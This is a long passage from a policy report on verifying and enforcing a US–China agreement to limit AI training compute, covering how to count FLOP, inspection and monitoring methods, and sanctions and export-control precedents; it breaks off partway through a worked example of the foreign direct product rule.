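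A limit on computing operations has to specify how to count them. Otherwise, a developer could claim that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one, which would double the number of 8-bit operations it could legally run. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Even a simple numerical limit can cause long disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they argued about how to measure the explosions, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990.

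### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. After three years, 1,200 chips at H100 speed, or about 530 B200s, could train it in 90 days, and the run would be far below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

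If talks lasted 30 months, as the anti-ballistic missile talks did, the threshold would be about 16 times too loose by the time anyone signed. The average rate of efficiency improvement may also understate the problem. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, and there would be little warning of another advance like it. AI is now speeding up AI research as well. If efficiency improved at twice the historical rate, it would rise ninefold a year, and today's threshold would be a hundred times too high in a little over two years.

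**Training after the first stage** creates another gap. If a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers only pretraining, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The total would be nearly twice the limit, yet the developer would not have broken it. To close the gap, the limit should count all compute used to change the model's parameters. It should also add up successive runs, since a developer could otherwise split one large run into ten small ones.

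**Compute used to run a model** is harder to limit. A developer can let a finished model think for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. None of this extra compute counts towards a training limit. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. AI is now speeding up that research, so an agreement written today would probably have to cover what large clusters do with existing models, which needs more invasive checks.

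Someone also has to keep lowering the limit. At a threefold annual improvement, it needs to fall by about 9% a month just to stay equally strict. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review it at least once a year. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could undo a reduction by doing nothing.

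A safer rule would reverse the default, so that the limit fell by two-thirds each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. But the limit couldn't keep falling for long. After four years, a limit of 10²⁴ would be down to about 10²², which four H100s can reach in 90 days, and no inspectorate could find every group of four chips.

MIRI's most controversial proposal is a ban on research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The best argument for it is that without such a ban, any compute limit eventually becomes either too loose to matter or too low to check. The ban would be very hard to verify, since developing a new algorithm may take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors placed inside some organisations.

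### Ways to check

No single method can show that a country is complying. The table compares the main ones.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production records | New chips and their first buyers | Older chips, resale, and what chips do | Customers' orders | Usable now |
| Declarations of data centres | Conflicts with other evidence | Whatever a government leaves out | Locations, which matter in a war | Usable now |
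| Inspection | Undeclared chips and false accounts of their use | Events between visits, and unsuspected sites | Possibly code, data and model weights | Usable now, but needs many people |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Large sites | Small sites, and what chips do | Very little | Usable now |
| Sensors inside data centres | Training disguised as other work | Perhaps skilled deception | Patterns of use | Laboratory tests and designs |
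| On-chip mechanisms | Location, clustering or banned uses | Older chips and successful tampering | Details of the work | Years away |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Small or loyal teams | Anything the person knows | Quick to legislate, slow to earn trust |

**Production records** are a good place to start because so few companies make advanced chips. Officials would compare what the factories shipped with what data centres declared, but even small gaps would matter. If records showed a million chips at H100 speed and owners could account for 98% of them, the missing 20,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 60 times the MIRI limit. Some of the missing chips would be broken or misrecorded, but officials couldn't tell how many. The records are least useful for chips that China makes for itself, unless China opens its factories to monitoring.

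**Declarations** give inspectors specific claims to check. Scher and colleagues propose that each country register every large cluster within 120 days, with its location, chip types and serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A false declaration is useful evidence because a government can't easily explain why it left a data centre off its register.

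**Inspection** has the longest record in arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now. The paper also cites a finding by Miles Brundage and others that the highest level of AI auditing, which is meant to detect active deception, isn't yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore confirm how many chips a site had sooner than they could establish what the chips had been used for.

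The rules for surprise inspections matter as much as the technology. Scher and colleagues would require the council's consensus before anyone could inspect a suspected site. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, though no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A simple fix would be to turn the draft's ceiling of 20 inspections a year in each country into a quota that the other side could use without permission. The New START nuclear treaty gave the United States and Russia this kind of right, with up to 18 inspections a year.

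**Satellites and power data** can reveal large clusters without anyone's permission. If each chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 320 draws less than half a megawatt and would not stand out on an industrial estate.

**Sensors inside a data centre** might show what the chips are doing without anyone reading the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, training was disguised as ordinary use, which is the right thing to test. But the experiment used one chip in a laboratory, and its results may not hold in a data centre whose owner has months to practise disguising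 its work.

Another approach is to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps for this purpose, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a device that both sides could trust. Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent Tuesday answering customers' questions. An inspector could pick one minute at random, run the declared model on the recorded questions and check whether its answers matched the recorded ones, which they wouldn't if the cluster had been training a new model instead.

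Slow network cables could also help, because training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, so slow cables may be less of a barrier to training than they used to be.

**On-chip mechanisms** are features of a chip or its control software that report or restrict what the chip does. A chip might report its location, which would also help to enforce trade rules, or stop working unless both governments renewed its licence. Relying on an earlier study, Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop features that can withstand a state's covert attempts to break them. Counting from their report in late 2025, the features would be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Adding them to existing chips could take another year or two, and would be possible only if the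 authorities already knew where the chips were. An off switch would also attract attackers, since anyone who learned to trigger it could shut down a rival's data centres.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that outsiders can't detect, such as a plan to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people at most are critical to the best models. They propose banning retaliation against people who report violations and offering them asylum. Each government would be inviting the other's scientists to inform on their own government, and neither has shown any sign of accepting this. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who could report it.

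### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a determined state could hide a cluster or spread its chips across many small sites. Twenty groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, would together have the 320 chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Working over ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but a patient government might accept the delay. Scher and colleagues would ban this kind of splitting, along with research into training methods that make it practical, but enforcing either ban requires detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of checking methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

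The usual reply is that a cheat has to evade every method at once. If four methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. But the methods are not really independent, because a government that falsifies its declarations can also falsify the sales records of its own chipmakers. If that leaves only two methods working, the chance of detection falls to 51%, just above the 50% that was enough in the two-state game described earlier when the penalty was large.

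The reply is therefore strongest for high thresholds, where a project needs tens of thousands of chips, so satellites could find it without the suspect's help. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet. Delay makes hiding easier, because a government that expects a treaty has a reason to build such a facility first.

Governments have good reason to worry about **spying**. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read all the code and data for a medium-sized training run, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, which neither country's laboratories would welcome. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors couldn't remove any data, that the technical body would log its staff's access, and that military and intelligence sites could have lighter checks. Lighter checks at those sites are risky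 because a government would be most likely to cheat there.

An agreement may work better if it demands less. Inspectors have to read code to find out which training methods a developer is using. But to confirm that nobody has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, they mainly need to count chips and know roughly how heavily the chips were used. A first agreement could therefore combine a high compute threshold with light checks, even though it would miss improvements in algorithms.

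Before agreeing on any limit, governments could also test how much exposure they can tolerate. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by notifying each other of major training runs and exchanging confidential reports that leave out weights and algorithms. There is at least some interest in this on both sides. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the US and China cooperate.

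Countries other than the two superpowers complain instead that a limit would **entrench the leaders**. The United States and China would hold the only two vetoes and keep the powerful models they had already trained, while India or Brazil could never legally train an equivalent. Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

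Scher and colleagues answer that the council could admit more members, that any country could join and use chips under supervision, and that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. The offer of more seats is weak because both founders would have to agree to dilute their own power. Access to chips and existing models is a more serious offer, especially for countries that have little of either. The agreement would also face opposition in Washington because, as Scher and colleagues concede, it would give up America's technological lead. An American president would have to defend that sacrifice at home while other governments objected that the agreement gave the United States a privileged position.

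## Attaching penalties to an AI agreement

Inspectors may establish that a government has hidden a data centre, but they don't usually decide how to respond. Somebody has to judge whether the government broke the agreement, choose a penalty, increase it if the breach continues and lift it when the breach ends. An accused government can escape punishment by blocking one of these steps. If it expects to succeed, even a severe penalty won't deter it from cheating.

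Iran's nuclear programme shows how many bodies a case can pass through. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gather the facts. The governments on the agency's board vote on whether to refer the country to the UN Security Council. The Council decides on sanctions, a committee of its members chooses which people and companies to list, and national authorities freeze their accounts. The board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026. The next day, Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not let sanctions return "under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

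The table compares four ways of attaching penalties to international rules.

| Model | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Penalty | How a country gets out | Has it reached a permanent Council member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Countries report their own data and a committee reviews it | A meeting of all members | Trade limits | Joining, or proving that it complies | Yes, Russia in the 1990s |
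| Iran deal's "snapback" | International Atomic Energy Agency | Any participant can start it | Earlier UN sanctions return | A new Council resolution | No |
| Financial Action Task Force | Assessors from other members | All members, by consensus | Public listing, then financial countermeasures | Finishing an action plan and passing a visit | Yes, Russia was on the first blacklist from 2000 to 2002 |
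| Ordinary Council sanctions | Expert panels | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Asset freezes and embargoes | A new Council resolution | No |

### Trade limits on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members ban trade in these chemicals with non-members. For the original list, the import ban began in 1990 and the export ban in 1993, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. Members also promise to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and to give no new subsidies or insurance for such exports.

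Each country that joined left those still outside with one fewer supplier and one fewer customer, so staying out became steadily more expensive. A meeting of the members can exempt a non-member from the ban if it shows that it keeps to the limits, so no country need lose trade merely for refusing to sign. A country that accepts the limits on some chemicals counts as a non-member only for the rest.

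Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade limits were probably not the only reason, because chemical companies had developed substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute.

The Protocol's members have also dealt with a great power that missed its targets. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop production by the deadline. The other members confined most of its exports to former Soviet states and tied foreign aid to its progress. Russia objected but accepted the aid, and closed its production lines in 2000. This is the most encouraging precedent here for an AI agreement, although Russia was poor at the time and gained no military advantage from making refrigerants.

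Experience with Article 4 also suggests that a ban on trade in AI products could be hard to enforce. The article required members to determine by 1994 whether they could ban goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. They concluded that they couldn't, because customs officers can't tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. Customs officers could stop chips fairly easily, but they couldn't tell software written by an illegally trained model from any other software.

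### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 Iran deal tried to solve the veto problem in advance. Under Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to comply. Unless the Council then voted within 30 days to keep sanctions relief in place, the old sanctions returned automatically. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, since a permanent member could use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to stop them.

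Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Russia and China made a late attempt to postpone the sanctions by six months, but won only four of the nine votes they needed (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The sanctions returned at the end of September, so the trigger worked as its drafters intended.

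Russia, China and Iran say that the snapback of UN sanctions never legally took effect. As Sedehi explains, the deal had a dispute procedure that gave 15 days each to a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board. The Europeans began this procedure in 2020 but never completed it. They had themselves rejected Iran's reasons for cutting back its compliance, saying that Iran had skipped the same steps. The three governments also argue that the Europeans had broken their promises to make sanctions relief usable, and that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

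The argument about broken promises looks legally weaker, because the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept such claims. But Russia and China can stop the sanctions from being properly enforced without winning in court.

The sanctions committee works by consensus, so one objection within ten days can block the listing of a new company or even the agenda for a meeting. In September 2026 the committee had no chair and no experts. A US proposal to extend the experts' mandate for a year won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The experts would have looked into both countries' dealings with Iran. A VOA editorial giving the US government's view accuses Russia of buying Iranian missiles and supplying attack helicopters in breach of the resolutions.

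The dispute also affected unrelated sanctions. Council members agree on committee chairs as a package, so their disagreement over whether the Iran committee existed held up all the appointments. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that no committee had a chair six months into the year, the longest such gap since records of these decisions began in 1979. The Council's rotating presidents covered urgent tasks. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report, and Colombia circulated it in June.

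The United States now wants a monitoring body outside the Council's control, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). One precedent is the group of like-minded governments that took over monitoring of North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024. Such a group can publish evidence, but Russia and China have no reason to accept its findings.

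The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by putting the trigger and any compulsory consultations in one document, saying whether a country that has broken its own promises can still use the trigger, and appointing the investigators for a long fixed term before anyone needs them. Countries that comply would also have to get real relief from sanctions, because a government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does gains little by complying.

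### Listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other members visit a country and publish a report on its laws and how well they work. If the failings are serious, the country usually gets about a year to fix them. If it doesn't, the members can put it on a "grey list" with an action plan, and it stays there until it finishes the plan and assessors visit to confirm this. The task force also keeps a blacklist, which has long included Iran and North Korea, and asks all countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the countries on it.

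The Financial Action Task Force's grey list carries no formal sanctions. Most of the penalty comes from banks and investors, who become more cautious about listed countries. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Turkey, a G20 member, was on the list from October 2021 until June 2024 and changed its laws and supervision to get off it.

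Russia passed a law against money laundering while it was on the task force's first blacklist, from June 2000 to October 2002. But Russia had not yet joined the task force, and listing works much less well on powerful members. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for its checks on who really owns companies, but the members did not list it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it back on the blacklist, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Decisions need consensus, so a few sympathetic members can keep a country off the list.

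An AI version could still influence the countries that host data centres. If independent assessors reported that a country didn't know who was using its chips, cloud companies might hesitate to build there and lenders might hesitate to finance them, even if no government imposed an embargo. But the United States is the largest market for AI and home to most of these companies, so a bad report would do it little harm.

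### Who could actually be bound

Ordinary Security Council sanctions can't bind the United States or China, because either would veto a resolution against itself, and both can also veto sanctions on their friends. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) points out that the Council became much more active after the Cold War, imposing mandatory sanctions eight times between 1991 and 1994 after only two cases in the previous 45 years. All of these cases involved smaller states or armed groups.

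A snapback could get round the veto in theory. The Security Council would first have to adopt sanctions against China or the United States, suspend them and allow them to return if that country broke the AI agreement. The target would have to vote for this or abstain, which is hard to imagine. The target could also block enforcement afterwards, as Russia and China have done with the sanctions on Iran.

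Trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's are more promising because they need no Security Council vote. Each member changes its own law and stops its own exports, so the target's consent isn't needed. Whether the limits hurt the target depends on what the members control. Robert Trager and others have proposed one such limit, which would restrict trade with countries that lack AI certification. Losing American and Taiwanese chips would be a severe penalty for most countries, but the penalty for China would shrink each year as its own industry improved.

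### Do joint sanctions work better?

Research is unclear on whether sanctions work better when more countries join them, partly because scholars disagree about how often sanctions work at all. Most diplomats assume that wider participation helps.

The best-known data come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), whose third edition draws on 174 case studies. Most of the debate concerns the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases since 1914. Hufbauer and colleagues gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure 40 cases succeeded, just over a third.

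Pape went through the 40 successes again and accepted five:

- In 18 cases, he found that direct or indirect military force settled the dispute.
- In eight, he found no evidence that the target made the concession.
- Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, which excludes disputes about trade itself.
- Three were too unclear to judge.

Pape's recount puts the success rate of economic sanctions at about 4%. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

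The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues credited sanctions that helped alongside other pressure, including military pressure, while Pape asked what sanctions could do on their own. Pape's figure is therefore worrying for anyone who hopes that penalties could replace force in a confrontation over AI, but there is somewhat more reason for hope if penalties only need to add pressure.

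Neither figure measures deterrence properly, because a penalty may never be imposed if the threat of it makes a government comply. The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions fully achieved 35% of their aims in a newer database, but that success rates in another database rise when researchers also count threats. An AI agreement would rely mainly on threats, so the low success rates probably understate how effective its penalties could be.

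*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) found that joint sanctions won larger concessions when an international organisation backed them, but did significantly worse than a single country acting alone when none did. Earlier studies had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Drezner used the data from Hufbauer and colleagues, graded cooperation on four levels, and separated the 24 episodes in which an international organisation backed the sanctions from those in which none did.

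Drezner attributes this to backsliding. A country may join a coalition sincerely and then face complaints from exporters who are losing business. If it leaves, other members wonder why they should keep losing business too. The target knows this and waits. An international organisation can reassure each member that the others are keeping their sanctions in place, compensate those that suffer most, and give politicians a reason to resist their exporters. In 1993–94, for example, Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing.

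Coalitions might instead do badly because countries seek allies only for the hardest disputes. Drezner tested this and found that cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since nobody can directly measure how determined a government is. The sample is also limited, because of the 110 episodes he graded in one comparison, 61 had no cooperation and only ten had a significant amount.

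Bapat and Clifton Morgan reached a different result in 2009 using TIES, a larger data set on threatened and imposed sanctions. They found that joint sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, though the advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution took part. Extra members add pressure when a coalition wants one thing, but if they want several things, the target can satisfy some of them and split the group, unless an institution holds it together. A later version of the data, with 1,412 cases, gave similar results.

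The periods covered might explain part of the disagreement, since Drezner's cases start in 1914 and the first version of TIES covers only 1971 to 2000. An update of the older data in Cato Unbound gives separate figures for cases where the United States acted alone. Subtracting these from the figures for all American cases gives the following success rates.

| Period | United States alone | United States with others |
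|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 of 19 (53%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| 1970–2014 | 11 of 54 (20%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

Joint sanctions did about equally well in both periods, but unilateral US sanctions became much less successful. This may be because targets could more easily replace American goods as the rest of the world grew richer. These raw percentages don't account for how difficult each case was, so they are only suggestive. But they fit both studies, since combining the two periods would hide the recent advantage of joint sanctions.

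The purpose of the sanctions matters at least as much. Between 1970 and 2014, sanctions won modest policy changes in 16 of 35 attempts but failed in all ten attempts to stop a military adventure. A government that thought transformative AI would decide the balance of power would probably resist as stubbornly as one at war.

### Countries that profit from staying out

Bryan Early's research explains why sanctions can fail even when the coalition imposing them holds together. A country cut off from its usual suppliers has to pay more, and traders elsewhere can earn the difference. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 in Germany and a sanctioned buyer will pay $150,000. A trader in a country outside the coalition can import the machine legally, resell it and keep up to $50,000, less shipping and bribes. If a neighbouring country stops its own traders from making such sales, business moves to the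 remaining traders, whose profits may rise.

Early distinguishes these traders from governments that help a target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. The traders are often friendly with the country imposing the sanctions. Early found that America's allies were particularly likely to trade heavily with countries the United States had sanctioned. These allies have open economies and well-connected companies, and they don't expect the United States to punish a friend severely. Dubai's trade with Iran is an example.

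A sanctioning organisation's size can also be a weakness. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic* (2014), Early and Robert Spice expect small bodies such as the EU to secure their members' cooperation much better than the UN. This is plausible because a small body can watch its members more closely, but it also leaves more non-member countries where traders can operate. For chips, a small group that includes all the main producers may therefore be best at agreeing on controls, but it would still need help from the countries through which chips pass.

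### The coalition against Russia

The sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are the best recent test of coordinated penalties. Dozens of countries took part, including most of those that make advanced electronics. No single organisation ran the sanctions, though EU members acted under shared EU law.

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a common high-priority list of 50 customs categories, largely from parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons. Integrated circuits are in the top tier. The list lets a customs officer in Kazakhstan and a bank in Germany look for the same goods, without working out which of thousands of controlled items matter most.

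Mariani, in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, reports that EU controls reduced export flows to Russia by 54% relative to 2021. This figure covers only direct trade from the EU, so it doesn't show how much Russia went without.

The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods that its forces needed on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only around 10% less than before the sanctions. Companies based in the coalition countries produced roughly 44% of these goods by value. The goods arrived mainly through places such as China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Some of the 44% came from factories that these companies own in Asia, so not all of it was exported from a coalition country and then resold, and there is no reliable figure for the share that was.

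China also supplied its own goods. American officials said in 2024 that about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 had come from China, but that figure includes Western chips shipped through China as well as Chinese ones.

These results fit Early's theory better than Drezner's. The coalition did not collapse, and the EU kept renewing its sanctions, although Mariani thinks alignment with Washington is fraying. The bigger problem was countries that had never joined. Stronger coordination among members could not have solved this without some way to influence those countries.

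The sanctions did not stop the war, but they made Russia pay more for parts, wait longer and sometimes settle for worse ones. Pape calls this kind of denial a strategic embargo and treats it as separate from sanctions meant to change a government's mind, so we can infer little about it from the success rates above. Chip controls could likewise slow a rival that never makes a concession. But they would need to leak much less than the controls on Russia did, because a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips could be enough for a very large training run.

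### What carries over to AI

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the other would have to penalise it directly, mainly through its part of the chip supply chain and with whatever help it could get from allies. Both countries have already used economic pressure on each other. According to Mariani, China put controls on seven categories of rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and added five more in October. The following month, it suspended the October controls for a year. The United States paused its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended its restrictions to companies related to those on the Entity List. Economic pressure can therefore change a superpower's policy quickly. But both sides were bargaining over trade measures they could easily reverse, whereas an AI penalty would have to make one of them abandon a project it considered vital. SIPRI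 notes that China has signalled it will retaliate against whatever tools the EU deploys, so allies that helped impose a penalty would need to expect some retaliation too.

**A penalty must also take away something the target still has.** If the United States already denies China its best chips, it can't threaten to deny them for breaking an AI agreement. It would first have to allow some sales on condition that China complied. The Trump administration has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the Chinese government has restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Threatening to stop those sales would put little pressure on China because it is already learning to do without the chips.

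**Timing is a harder problem.** Suppose an undeclared site needs 90 days to train a banned model. A satellite spots the site on day 30, and inspectors get in on day 44 and report on day 60. A 30-day clock like the one in the Iran deal would run out on day 90, just as the model was finished. The compulsory dispute procedure would add more than a month. The target would only then begin to feel the sanctions. In Drezner's data, sanctions episodes most often lasted less than a year, but the average was about five years.

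An AI agreement should therefore penalise steps that come before the harm and are easy to confirm, such as refusing an inspection or leaving a large site off the register. The table gives one possible set of responses.

| Event | Who confirms it | Response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or contradictory declaration | The agreement's technical staff | Private warning and a short deadline | The country corrects the declaration |
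| Refusal of an inspection | Nobody has to judge, because the deadline simply passes | Chip and equipment deliveries stop automatically | Inspectors enter and finish their work |
| Strong evidence of a banned training run | A standing panel, within days | The run must pause, and deliveries stop if it doesn't | The panel clears the site |
| Confirmed breach | The same panel, after hearing the accused | Longer trade limits, and the other side may relax its own limits | Monitors control the chips and the model |

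Export licences could make the second response automatic. If each licence lapsed after 90 days unless inspectors certified the buyer's country, no new vote would be needed to stop deliveries. This follows the same logic as the Iran snapback but relies on national laws, so Russia or China could not block it in a UN committee. However, it would stop only new chips, so a government that already had enough for its secret run could finish it.

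A false alarm, whether accidental or malicious, would also do harm, because stopping deliveries on weak evidence would punish an innocent country and give it a reason to leave the agreement. The automatic response should therefore apply to refused inspections, since the accused country can end it the same day by letting inspectors in. A panel can take a little longer over evidence that is open to dispute.

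When one side breaks an arms control agreement, the traditional remedy is to let the other relax its own limits, and this is probably the most believable threat either superpower could make. It is also dangerous for AI, because both governments would then be racing to develop it. The agreement could reduce that danger by allowing only a proportionate response, such as one training run of the same size, though a government that thought it was falling behind might not stop at one.

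Lifting the penalty would be harder than in any of the earlier precedents, because inspectors could never certify that a forbidden model was gone. Russia could show that it had closed a chemical plant, and a country can show assessors its new banking laws, but a government that has trained a forbidden model can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks. Inspectors could watch the large clusters needed to run the model widely, but the other side would still have to decide whether to end the penalty without proof of deletion. If it never ended the penalty, the offender would have no reason to give up the chips.

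## Aligning export control lists and legal powers among allies

A threat to cut off chips or chipmaking machines works only if every government that licenses them can carry it out. The machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and each country's government can refuse an export only if its law covers the item, the buyer or the purpose.

Governments that want to have the same control need to do four things:

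1. **Agree on a technical definition.** Officials need something they can measure. For lithography machines, one measure is overlay, the error in lining up one layer of a chip with the layer below. A Dutch rule of 2023 covered the most precise machines, with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less. An older ASML model fell just outside it, and Chinese factories went on buying that model.
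2. **Write the definition into each national list.** An international list has no legal force until each government does this.
3. **Give each government power over end uses and end users.** No list will include an ordinary vacuum pump, so officials who want to keep one out of an advanced chip factory need the power to require a licence because of the purpose or the buyer.
4. **Align licence decisions.** Two countries with identical lists can still give different answers. American officials presume that they will refuse to export controlled chips to China. Japan did not adopt that presumption for the chipmaking tools it listed in 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2025 study from a Washington think tank.

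The controls should also start on the same day. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced similar controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis in which China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan.

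An export control list on its own is easy to get around. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the Western allies aligned their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It met in Paris from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell the Soviet bloc sensitive items on the common lists.

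Common lists did not prevent CoCom's best-known failure. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. CoCom's lists covered machines this precise, but the exporters described them to officials as a simpler model. An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first found no violation. They acted in 1987, after the American government pressed them.

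Congress then banned Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. American pressure improved Japanese enforcement, but the Soviet Union kept the machines. Analysts still dispute how much difference they made, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has 42 members. Unlike in CoCom, no member can block another's sale, because each government decides its own licences. But every member has to agree before an item is added to the common list, so a single government can prevent a new control.

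Russia, a member from the start, is a target of Western chip controls, so it has little reason to stop vetoing new items. The other members can't easily expel it, because they decide by consensus and Russia would have to agree.

Wassenaar would be a poor fit for the chip controls even without Russia. CSIS notes that members can usually add items only once a year and that an addition can take up to three years in good conditions. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state, which rules out a control aimed only at China.

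Smaller groups of states have therefore begun to agree on controls informally and write them into their own laws. Officials call this "Wassenaar minus one". Britain, France, Spain and Canada, among others, listed quantum computers and some chip technologies in this way in 2023 and 2024. The United States followed in September 2024. It waived its new licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls too.

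In September 2025 the European Commission added many of the items whose listing had been blocked at Wassenaar to the EU's common list, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It treated these as items that member states had already committed to control in the export control groups. Exporters in all 27 countries now need a licence to export them, even in countries that had never listed them.

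Another advantage of parallel lists is that Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member, can adopt them. But the groups have no permanent staff to notice when national definitions diverge, and each government still updates its list on its own schedule.

### How American law reaches a foreign machine

The United States can control some foreign goods without waiting for its allies. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

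Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine, which carves circuits into silicon, and a Chinese chip factory orders one for $8 million. The machine contains $1 million of controlled American parts. The company's lawyers would work through these questions:

1. **Does the machine have enough American content for the ordinary rules to apply?** The usual threshold for China is 25% of the value. This machine has 12.5%, so the answer is no.
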